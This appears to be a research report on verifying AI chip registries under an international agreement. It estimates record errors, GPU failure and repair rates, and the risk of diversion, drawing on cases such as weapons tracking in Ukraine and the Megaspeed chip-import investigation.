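An inspector may have to switch off a server and open it to read a chip's printed label. Software can read the chip's own identifier while the machine runs, but the operator controls that software, so the inspector needs some way to check the result remotely or in person. Software can also split one H100 into as many as seven virtual chips, which could cause miscounts. An agreement would also have to say whether Nvidia's B200, which has two pieces of silicon in a single package, counts as one chip or two.

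Opening a sample of servers costs money and takes up computing time. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimated the cost of inspecting AI data centres, including interruptions, and concluded that the burden would be lower than or similar to what states already accept in nuclear inspections. The estimate covers only inspections of computing-intensive AI development. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because developers could spread one training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. More sites would mean more trucks, more spares stores and more people typing in serial numbers.

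Chips in transit need their own rule. The simplest is that a chip stays on the sender's books until the receiver confirms its serial number, so that each chip is on exactly one set of books. This is why the 64 chips on the truck counted as missing from the ledger's site and not from their destination.

The number of missing chips is also a poor measure of the missing computing power. Thirty A100s, an older Nvidia model with about a third of the H100's speed, are 10 H100-equivalents, while thirty B200s are about 70. Converting the whole inventory before comparing it would add errors, since a B200 counts as about 2.3 or 2.5 H100s depending on the version. If the operator uses one figure and the inspector the other, 10,000 B200s produce a gap of 2,000 H100-equivalents even when no chips are missing. It is safer to match the serial numbers first and convert only the missing chips.

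### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

When head office books 56 chips to the wrong site, the records show 56 too many at that site and 56 too few at the correct one. These errors cancel in the national total if both sites are in the same country. Otherwise, both governments have a discrepancy to explain. Discrepancies from late entries disappear once someone records them.

A duplicate entry records a chip that doesn't exist and so can't be found, and this error does not cancel out. Software can block a repeated serial number, but it will accept a duplicate whose serial number was mistyped.

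The most dangerous error is failing to enter a chip in the register. Inspectors may find the chip as a surplus if it stays in the building, but if somebody takes it before the first inspection, the register will still match their count. A very small gap between the two might therefore mean that the register is accurate, or that it omits the chips most likely to disappear. Inspectors could check for omissions by comparing the register with the manufacturer's shipping records. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the chip factories, partly because so few companies make advanced chips.

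The opening stock is a special problem because the first declaration would cover every chip installed before the agreement began. If the operator in the example omitted or mistyped 0.1% of the 96,000 chips, the declaration would contain 96 errors before the first year of inspections started.

### Record errors in shops

Retailers' computers reorder goods according to stock records, so a wrong record leaves shelves empty or overfull (Kang and Gershwin, 2004). DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate.

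In the study, a record is the number of units of one product in one store. If the computer shows 20 bottles of shampoo and the shelf holds 19, the record is wrong. If each bottle had a 5% chance of being miscounted, independently of the others, the chance that a record of 20 bottles is wrong would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A unit error rate of a few percent could therefore produce the study's 65%, which doesn't imply that 65,000 entries would be wrong in a register of 100,000 individually numbered chips. Even 5% is probably too high for chips, since they don't pass through store checkouts.

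The pattern of the errors may be more useful than the rate. DeHoratius and Raman found that 26.4% of the variation in accuracy lay between product categories and only 2.7% between stores. If the same holds for chips, inspectors should expect different error rates for spare boards and for racks in daily use. The small difference between stores may not apply to data centres, though, because all 37 stores belonged to one company and an agreement would cover many.

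DeHoratius and Raman also found that stores' auditing practices reduced the errors. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied about 24,000 products in 11 stores to learn how promotions and perishable goods affect the records, but these factors have little to do with data centres.

An experiment with radio tags is a better model for research on chips. *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2021) describes how staff in 13 stores counted every product in one category every day for 23 weeks. Eight stores began using tags that corrected the records automatically, and the other five did not. Governments could run the same kind of trial in a few data centres before they have to agree on a tolerance.

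### Serial-numbered weapons in Ukraine

The closest comparison with a chip registry is an American programme for weapons given to foreign governments. US officials list the most sensitive items by serial number in a central database, and each item must be checked within 90 days and then once a year. The Defense Department estimates that a night vision device costs $16,115 and a Javelin missile $78,838, prices in the same range as those of AI chips.

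DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that in June 2023, checks were overdue for $1.0 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion in monitored weapons sent to Ukraine. An overdue check does not mean that a missile is missing, because the missile could be in its crate or a soldier could have fired it months earlier. The inspector general did not investigate whether anybody had diverted weapons.

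The review also looked at 174 items that officials had added to the database over about four months. Nobody had checked 22% of them. Officials had entered 83% only after the item had gone to Ukraine, between 4 and 27 days later. They took between 7 and 15 months to enter some gripstocks, the reusable launching handles for Stinger missiles. A gripstock stolen during that time would not have appeared as missing in the database, and neither would a stolen chip that nobody had entered.

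DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. Faster paperwork contributed to the drop. In a sample of 141 items that the US had sent directly, officials entered 137 within 45 days, including 100 within a week.

Overdue checks also fell for two reasons that a chip agreement could not rely on as easily. Ukrainian forces had begun reporting their own inventories every quarter, whereas a treaty's inspectors would be there to check the inspected country's reports. Officials also took items off the overdue list once Ukraine reported them lost, destroyed or fired. The 12% therefore doesn't mean that someone had seen the other 88% of everything sent.

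Ukrainian forces mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, and later reported that they still had them. Such mistakes are harmless in themselves, but they show that a loss report proves little without physical evidence.

The records were worst for weapons that reached Ukraine through a third country. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 (30%) had no inventory data, and officials had entered 50 only after Ukraine had counted them or the transfer papers had arrived. In a sample of 173 recent deliveries of all kinds, only seven items (4%) had none, and all seven came through third countries. American liaison offices in the sending countries often did not know about the shipments. In one batch of Stinger missiles and gripstocks that officials added to Ukraine's list, 99% of the items had no inventory data. A US official in the sending country thought the items had never left.

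The American definition of "lost" would also cause trouble in a chip agreement. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) explains that an item is lost when nobody can account for it and nobody knows that it was destroyed, which is almost exactly the definition of an unreconciled chip. But a loss report moves the item to an inactive status in the American database, so an operator under the same rule could close the cases of the 30 unreconciled chips by filing loss reports. The final reports also came late, on average 301 days after the loss, about ten times the limit.

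According to Lead IG (2026), a quarterly report to Congress by US inspectors general, the US military still has no credible evidence of illicit diversion of weapons from Ukraine, and all the losses Ukraine has reported happened in combat. The report does not count weapons captured on the battlefield as diverted. That is reasonable for judging whether Ukraine has kept its promises, but an agreement that limits computing power would have to take into account where the chips ended up.

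Record-keeping can also get worse. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Defense Department kept records for 69% of the same programme's items in Israel before the war in Gaza and 44% in November 2024. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

### Spare parts for the F-35

The F-35 fighter programme shows that large losses can happen without a war. Contractors manage the US Defense Department's pool of F-35 spare parts at more than 50 sites. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) found that one contractor had lost, damaged or destroyed over a million parts, worth more than $85 million, since May 2018. The programme office had reviewed less than 2% of these losses.

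The average lost part was worth about $85, and the pool includes bolts and screws, so most of the million lost parts are a poor guide to chip losses. But the contractor also lost 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million, or about $94,000 each. It lost them in late 2019 and had still not reported them to the programme office in October 2022, so a high price did not guarantee that anybody would investigate a loss.

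These losses can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knew how many parts there were. AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says* reports that the programme office spent about $12 million on an inventory and still couldn't give the number of parts or their locations. The department and its contractors disagreed about whether the parts were government property held under a contract, so nobody had to enter them in the government's system. In July 2025, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open. Cloud companies often house chips that belong to somebody else, or rent chips to customers who rent them to others, so a registry would need to name one party responsible for each chip.

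### An estimate for chips

Most record errors happen when something moves. The illustrative ledger has 15,800 movements in the year, counting each delivery, replacement, transfer, return and destruction once per chip. The number of unreconciled chips from record errors alone then depends on the assumed share of movements recorded wrongly and the assumed share of those errors that staff later correct.

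| Movements recorded wrongly | Errors in a year | Left if staff resolve 90% | Left if staff resolve 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 158 | 16 | 2 |
| 4% | 632 | 63 | 6 |
| 30% | 4,740 | 474 | 47 |

The bottom two rows use the shares of weapons without inventory data in the two Ukrainian samples. These shares are pessimistic for chips, because a missing check is not the same as a wrong entry and chips are not used in combat. The 30% figure might still apply to chips that pass through several countries and resellers before anybody registers them. A data centre that scans every board on arrival should do much better than 4%. A guessed error rate of 1%, with staff resolving nine errors in ten, gives 16 unreconciled chips a year, or 0.016% of the stock.

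There are two reasons to expect a lower number. Chips earn money, so an operator soon notices when a running one stops responding, and outside auditors check the financial accounts that list the chips. Neither safeguard covers a spare board in a cupboard or an old chip waiting for the shredder, so the errors would probably be concentrated there. One forgotten form can also leave out a server with eight chips or a rack with 72, so a site that averages 16 unreconciled chips a year could easily have none in one year and 72 in the next.

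An audit of a large data centre would be better evidence than any of these comparisons, but it would need a large sample. If inspectors checked 173 chips at random and found every record correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence, or 1,700 chips at this site. To show that the rate was below 30 in 100,000, they would need to check about 10,000 chips and find no errors. Governments can't get the error rate from their existing AI rules either. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers to report their own computing power and have no independent technical means of checking it.

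Returns and replacements make up 3,900 of the ledger's 15,800 movements, about a quarter. That share depends on how often chips fail.

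## How many AI chips fail, and what happens to them when they go for repair?

The ledger for 100,000 chips includes an assumed 2,000 returns for repair in a year, about 2% of the stock. Published failure figures for AI hardware range from under 1% a year to 5% a month, so that assumption could be much too high or much too low. Much of the spread arises because engineers use "failure" for at least four different events.

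A job interruption occurs when a training run stops. Thousands of chips work in sync during training, so one fault can halt them all, and that fault may be in a cable or the software. A recoverable error is a fault that a chip reports but can keep working after, such as a corrupted value in its memory that a restart clears. A board is out of service when staff have removed it or switched off its server because the board reports too many errors or the server can't detect it. Some of these boards work again after a repair, but a permanently dead chip can't be repaired.

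After an interruption or a recoverable error, every chip is still in its slot, so the inventory doesn't change. When a board goes out of service, the register changes at least to show its move from a rack to a shelf. A dead chip should eventually come off the register.

Inspectors would find some faults much easier to confirm than others. Meta (2025) separates static errors, in which a device won't power on, from transient ones, which may appear only under a certain load or when the device overheats. A simple check finds a static error, but a chip with a transient error might pass every test during an inspection.

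### Interruptions to training

The most quoted figures come from Meta's 2024 training of the language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

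The 419 interruptions had many causes, and many did not involve a dead chip. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) quotes Meta's figure that GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) accounted for 58.7% of them, and even a GPU fault often needs only a restart. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of a single H100 at about one per 50,000 hours, which is almost exactly what 419 interruptions on 16,384 chips would give. That rate works out to 17.5% over a year of 8,760 hours, but the share of H100s that die each year is lower because the rate includes interruptions that did not kill a chip.

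Meta has since published a more detailed breakdown in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Of the 678 classified interruptions, 155 came from the memory attached to the GPU and 50 from faulty arithmetic in the GPU itself. Another 122 came from devices on the server's internal connections, which include storage drives as well as GPUs. The rest had other causes, including software bugs, maintenance and network cables.

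One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of numerical errors to seven servers. Some of these machines produced wrong answers without reporting any fault, and engineers took several hours to several days to find each cause.

At this scale, an operator can get more computing done by removing chips that mostly work. Salpekar and colleagues expect a job on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes and to need up to 10 minutes to recover. A 10-minute stall wastes about 16,700 chip-hours, or nearly two years of work by one chip, so a chip that causes one such stall a year wastes more computing time than it contributes. Meta's newer recovery method cuts the stall to 3 minutes, but a chip that causes two crashes a year still wastes more than it contributes. Salpekar and colleagues credit the "aggressive isolation" of misbehaving GPUs with helping to move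 faulty arithmetic from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth.

A chip that is useless in a job that uses 100,000 chips could still work well in a group of eight. This matters for an agreement because the chips a large data centre scraps may include many that a less demanding user would want.

### Counts of replaced chips

The best counts of failed AI chips come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed its error logs over 895 days for 448 A100s and over 146 days for 608 H100s. Staff replaced four A100s that would not start up and two H100s with memory errors that could not be repaired.

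The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in that time, about 3,700 for each chip replaced. The H100s logged 1,821, or about 910 per replacement. More than half of the A100 errors were faults in handling memory addresses, which a bug in a user's program can cause. Other errors looked serious but did not change the inventory. In one incident, an A100 stopped responding and its server was unavailable for 23 hours until staff rebooted it, but the chip stayed in place.

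Delta made four replacements among its 448 A100s in 895 days, a rate of about 0.36% a year, and two among its 608 H100s in 146 days, about 0.82% a year. With so few replacements, these rates are very uncertain. At 95% confidence, the true annual rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's A100s were also busy only 51% of the time and its H100s 41%, so they may have been under less strain than chips in a commercial training cluster.

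*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a much smaller study, reports a similar failure rate for a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a model two generations older than the H100, that served language models for a year. Only eight of the 58 incidents were hardware failures that needed a replacement part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The study divides all eight failures by the 128 GPUs to get a yearly failure rate of 6.25%, but the rate for GPUs alone is 0.8%. The operators had stress-tested the chips before using them, which would have removed the weakest.

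Figures from companies are higher and harder to interpret. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. That adds up to 24 to 60% a year, but it covers all kinds of hardware, not only chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) sorts the maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Hardware accounts for 41% of the tickets, the building and its environment for 13%, and software for 46%. One type of hardware ticket covers chips whose uncorrected errors exceed a limit set by ByteDance, so a stricter limit would classify more chips in the same machines as faulty.

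The table converts the main figures to one scale. For the 32,000-GPU job, it assumes eight chips per server.

| Fleet | What the figure counts | Per 100,000 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Replaced chips | 360 |
| Second-hand V100s | Replaced chips | 780 |
| Delta, H100s | Replaced chips | 820 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPU memory, arithmetic or overheating | 3,300 |
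| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | The same, plus devices on internal connections | 5,200 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | All interruptions | 10,500 |
| Llama 3 training run | All interruptions | 17,300 |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 29,200 |

A reasonable estimate is that staff remove 400 to 5,000 boards per 100,000 each year. The lower end comes from counted replacements. The upper end comes from assuming that every interruption from a GPU or a device on the internal connections led staff to remove a different board. This overcounts because one board can cause several interruptions and some of the devices were storage drives, but it also misses boards that failed a health check between jobs and never interrupted anything, so 5,000 is only a rough ceiling. The ledger's 2,000 is within the range, though no study supports that number in particular. For permanently dead chips,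 several hundred a year is a better guess.

Operators could narrow the range by publishing how many boards they replace each year, and an agreement could require every large operator to report that number.

### Age, heat and chip generation

New machines fail more often. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) notes that servers are more likely to stop detecting their GPUs early in the server's life, and that this becomes less common with age. Faulty network cables follow the same pattern. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working through the recurring faults.

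An agreement that set its expected failure rate during a data centre's first year would therefore set it too high for later years, and a diverter could take chips and report them as failures. The rate could instead be too low if chips begin to wear out in their fourth or fifth year. Delta and the Meta jobs provide little evidence on this, because few H100s are old enough.

The BlueLM report also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after a repair. Some serial numbers would therefore go for repair several times, and returns would cluster in a small part of the fleet.

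Heat certainly slows chips down. Belotti and Chang work at Modal, which rents more than 20,000 GPUs from large cloud providers. They saw one provider's GPUs reach 94°C, at which point performance fell to about half its peak. Rates of critical errors also differed between providers, and an older GPU model had more memory errors in one region of one provider than elsewhere. The accuracy of stock records differed little between one retailer's shops, but a single failure rate for all data centres looks harder to defend.

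It is less clear whether heat destroys many chips. Cui and colleagues note that repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a GPU and its circuit board, a fault that reseating the board may fix. Cooling and overheating caused only three of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's mix of Nvidia and AMD chips, reports that Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that air alone can cool them.

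The chip's generation affects both what goes wrong and how often. On Delta, the average A100 went about 283,000 hours (32 years) between uncorrectable memory errors, and the average H100 about 89,000 hours (10 years), mainly because the H100s had more memory that could fail (96 gigabytes, compared with 40). Both models have 512 spare rows of memory to replace faulty ones, but the H100s ran out of usable spares eight times in 146 days, while the A100s never did in 895 days. Apart from its memory, the H100 was more reliable, with almost none of the faults in control circuits and connections that were common in the A100.

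Newer chips have more memory, with 180 gigabytes in the B200 and 288 in AMD's MI350X, according to Zhang and colleagues. At the H100's error rate per gigabyte, a B200 would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 5 years and an MI350X about every 3.4. These chips use a later type of memory and may have fewer errors per gigabyte. The H100s also remained usable after 92% of such errors, so the number of removals would rise much less than the number of errors.

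### A faulty chip's route to the repairer

Suppose a GPU in a registered data centre starts reporting memory errors. Monitoring software logs the fault, and the operator's tools move the job to another server. The chip remains in its slot, so the register is still correct.

Staff then decide whether they must return the board to its maker. Meta starts a return when the error rate exceeds the maker's threshold, so the maker's policy partly determines how many chips Meta sends back. If Nvidia lowered its threshold, returns would rise even if no more chips were failing.

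A technician pulls the board and puts it on a shelf, and the register should now record it as faulty and in storage. Companies that rent their GPUs skip this step. Modal, for example, takes the entire server out of use rather than trying to repair one bad GPU, and either reinstalls the server's software or returns it to the cloud provider. If the provider then sends the whole server away, eight registered chips leave because one is faulty.

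The maker may send the replacement before it receives the faulty board, which operators like because their servers are idle for less time. But until the operator returns the board, it has an extra chip, and the supposedly faulty one may still work. An operator could report a hundred working chips as faulty, receive a hundred replacements and delay returning the originals. The maker would notice and probably send a bill, but the operator might be happy to pay it.

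The faulty board then goes to the maker or its contractor, possibly abroad. Technicians there test it and may find that it works. They repair and reissue it, strip it for parts or scrap it. A refurbished board may go to a different customer from the one that returned it.

| Stage | Who holds the faulty chip | What the register should record | Can the site's inspectors see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Data centre | Nothing | Yes |
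| Removal | Data centre | Move from rack to storage | Yes |
| Replacement arrives | Data centre | New serial number | Yes, both chips |
| Shipment | Carrier | Return for repair, in transit | No |
| Testing and repair | Maker or contractor | Receipt by the repairer | Only if the repairer is inspected too |
| Reissue | Another customer | Delivery, under an old or new serial number | At the new site |
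| Scrapping | Maker or recycler | Certified destruction | Only if someone witnesses it |
| Resale of parts | Parts dealer | Often nothing | No |

There is little published data on how long a chip goes unverified while it is away for repair. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 recently introduced accelerators, reports that the outside servicer's schedule was the main bottleneck in repairing servers. If, for illustration, a board spends 10 days in transit and 45 days at the repairer, then 2,000 returns a year would mean that 2,000 × 55/365, or about 300 chips, are away at any moment. The range of 400 to 5,000 returns a year would give 60 to 750 chips.

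In the earlier ledger, only 30 chips were still unreconciled after the search. The repair chain could hold 300 at any one time, all properly documented. If the agreement made the repairer a registered site with its own inspections, chips would be unverified only during their 10 days in transit, and the number of unverified chips would fall from 300 to about 55.

### Warranties and the Shenzhen repair trade

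What happens to a failed chip depends largely on its warranty. Nvidia GPUs normally have a three-year warranty, during which the company usually replaces defective ones, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). After that, the owner has to pay for a repair or scrap the chip. A registry would probably show returns to a few large makers in the first three years, then repairs spread across small workshops.

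The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there. Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that repair them instead. One in Shenzhen, which had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years, began working on AI chips in late 2024 and was repairing up to 500 a month by July 2025. Its test room imitates a customer's data centre and has space for 256 servers. Another company repairs up to 200 a month.

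The repairs are cheap compared with a new chip. The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), and the smaller one about a tenth of the GPU's original price. A server with eight B200s costs more than 3 million yuan in China, or about 375,000 yuan per chip. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the repair firms' orders suggest that it is workable.

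Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. If so, 20 to 50% of chips would need one every year, far above any of the counted replacement rates. The sources may be right about their own customers, whose chips have in some cases run around the clock for years. But they also count repairs to fans and other parts, which would not count as chip failures elsewhere, and they sell repairs, which gives them some reason to overstate how often chips fail.

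The volume of repairs gives a rough check on the repair rate. At full capacity, the two firms would fix 8,400 chips a year. If 20 to 50% of chips need a repair each year, their customers own 17,000 to 42,000 chips. At Delta's H100 rate of 0.82%, they would own about a million, which is a large number for two workshops to serve. So the chips in China probably need repairs much more often than Delta's, or the firms overstated their business.

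The repair trade matters to a chip registry mainly because it makes dead boards worth money. The Shenzhen firms replace broken components, including memory, and scrapped boards are an obvious source of spares. Two dead boards with different faults could make one that works. The repaired board might have the printed serial number of one and the processor of the other, so an inspector who read only the label would record the wrong chip. The trade also shows that an owner cut off from the manufacturer can keep a fleet running for years, so a country that had diverted chips would not need Nvidia's help to maintain them.

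### The rule that broken chips count as working

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit proposal for dealing with faulty chips. It presents a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under Article V, paragraph 7, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without explicit permission.

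Under this rule, an operator gains nothing by reporting a working chip as broken, because the chip stays on the register and inspectors can still ask to see it. Nuclear operators can hide a diversion by exaggerating their waste, and the rule prevents the equivalent for chips. Inspectors also don't have to judge how broken a chip is, which may be impossible when the fault is transient. They would still need to check that the board they are shown is the registered one and not a cheap dead board with a copied label.

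Two other paragraphs of the article affect repairs. Each country must update its register, including serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days. It must also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, and the technical body must approve the move. There is an exception for safety or security emergencies, but none for repairs.

The draft also requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. If broken chips count as working, 17 broken H100s in a workshop would exceed that limit, so any repair depot holding that many would have to become a declared site. That would be a large change for the repair trade, but it would cut the number of unverified chips in the earlier example from about 300 to 55.

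The cost to an operator depends mostly on the maker. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, so a fleet of 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. The table shows the rule's effect at the low end of the failure range, the ledger's figure and the high end. It assumes inspectors come to witness destruction every six months, so a broken board waits three months on average.

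| Effect in a year | 400 removals | 2,000 removals | 5,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken boards in storage, on average | 100 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Extra spares to cover 14 days' notice | 15 | 77 | 192 |
| Price of those spares | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Price of new chips if the operator loses every warranty replacement | $12.5 million | $62.5 million | $156 million |

The delay places little burden on the operator. Cui and colleagues estimated that operators need about 5% more GPUs than a job requires to keep it available 99.9% of the time. A site that keeps this many extra GPUs already has thousands of spares, so another 192 would make little difference.

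If makers refused to replace boards that inspectors had destroyed on site, the lost warranty replacements would cost up to 5% of the fleet's price every year. Makers have good reason to want faulty boards back, because they learn from them why chips fail. The treaty's technical body could avoid the problem by approving returns to a monitored depot, or makers could accept a destruction certificate in place of the board. The draft permits both, but it leaves the details of destruction to an unwritten annex.

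If the parts of a dead board are worth a tenth as much as a new one, the ban on salvage would also cost an operator with 2,000 removals a year about $6 million. Repairers would have fewer spare parts, so more repairable chips would become scrap. That may suit a treaty that aims to limit computing power, but honest operators would lose money because of a risk that comes from a few others.

Counting broken chips as working would matter more if an agreement capped a country's total computing power, which this draft does not do. The 500 boards in storage would then use up 0.5% of a 100,000-chip allowance. Operators would press for frequent destruction visits, which would leave inspectors with fewer old boards to track.

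## How many AI chips have been stolen or gone missing so far?

Record errors and repairs might leave a few hundred chips in every 100,000 without a confirmed location, but the largest publicly known gap is far bigger. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's staff later found about 86,000 at its sites. That left a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

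### Who counted Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed buys AI chips and rents out their computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, mostly in Malaysia. Its customers include the Chinese internet company Alibaba. US rules restrict sending advanced chips to China but allow Chinese companies to rent chips located elsewhere. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming firm and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times as much.

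Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) explains that Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. The 86,000 figure came from Nvidia, which visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and shared the results with US officials. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that Nvidia had catalogued "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". This suggests that Nvidia's staff counted machines and multiplied by the number of chips in each, without checking every serial number.

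Both counts have weaknesses. The customs records cover only two countries, so 136,000 is a minimum. Nvidia supplied the chips it counted and would be embarrassed if any were missing. The dates don't match either. One batch of chips arrived about a month before Bloomberg published, possibly after Nvidia's visits.

The mismatch may also be larger than the gap of 50,000 suggests. More than half of the imported chips, over 68,000, were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If that means 5,000, at least 63,000 Blackwells were missing. The sites would then have held about 81,000 older chips, although the customs records list fewer than 68,000. Some of the older chips may have come through a third country or from a nearby reseller. Comparing serial numbers would show whether they did.

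Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that it had visited and confirmed the chips were where they should be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. According to a company official, Nvidia's staff had also visited warehouses and established that none of the chips had ended up in China. The official would not say whether enough chips were in storage to account for the gap. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

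The warehouse explanation is plausible. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (the US government then scrapped it). A company hurrying to beat that deadline could easily receive chips before it had anywhere to install them. But a smuggler would also have wanted to buy before the deadline, and most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months by December. At the average import price of about $34,000, leaving 50,000 chips idle would tie up $1.7 billion of hardware.

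### Megaspeed in 2026

Even the chips that Nvidia found may have moved since. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which hosted Megaspeed's largest site by far, told its lenders that it had given all 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's capacity to another company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That is enough power for roughly 68,000 H100s, at about one kilowatt each. Nvidia declined to comment on whether it had known of the change or had visited recently.

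In November 2026 the case became a political scandal in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reported a further Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At the earlier average price, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. Some of these may already be in the 136,000, because that count ran to November 2025.

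Two days later, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and to verify independently that it complies with export controls. A census is the obvious way to settle the matter, but because Megaspeed is paying for this one, it would be much more convincing if the firm published the serial numbers it found, or at least let US officials compare them with Nvidia's shipping records.

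On 17 November the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. According to their joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. The departments did not say how many chips the agents found or whether they counted any. Malaysia's trade ministry had seen no clear evidence of violations in December 2025, but by November 2026 Malaysia was also investigating.

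The Commerce Department then put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a list of organisations that American exporters can't freely supply, because of concerns about diversion to China. Megaspeed may still be able to buy less powerful chips, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026). The timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no criminal charges by 1 December. The following day, Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, though Huang says Nvidia did not know.

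A letter to Nvidia that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 2 December cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. That is 2.6 times Bloomberg's figure, over a shorter period, so even the size of Megaspeed's purchases is in doubt. If the average price were the same, Megaspeed would have bought about 355,000 chips, and the gap would be about 269,000 instead of 50,000. The two news outlets may have counted different things, such as orders and deliveries, or deliveries to different countries. But a treaty inspector with only these two figures could not have set an opening balance even for this one company.

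| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia, reported by Bloomberg | 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion |
| Nvidia's site visits | 2025 | About 86,000 chips |
| US and Singaporean inspection | June 2025 | No number published |
| Purchases reported by the Wall Street Journal | March 2024 to June 2025 | Nearly $12 billion |
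| Imports after Nvidia's cut-off, reported by Bloomberg | From 2025 | $787 million |
| Census led by a law firm | Announced November 2026 | No result so far |

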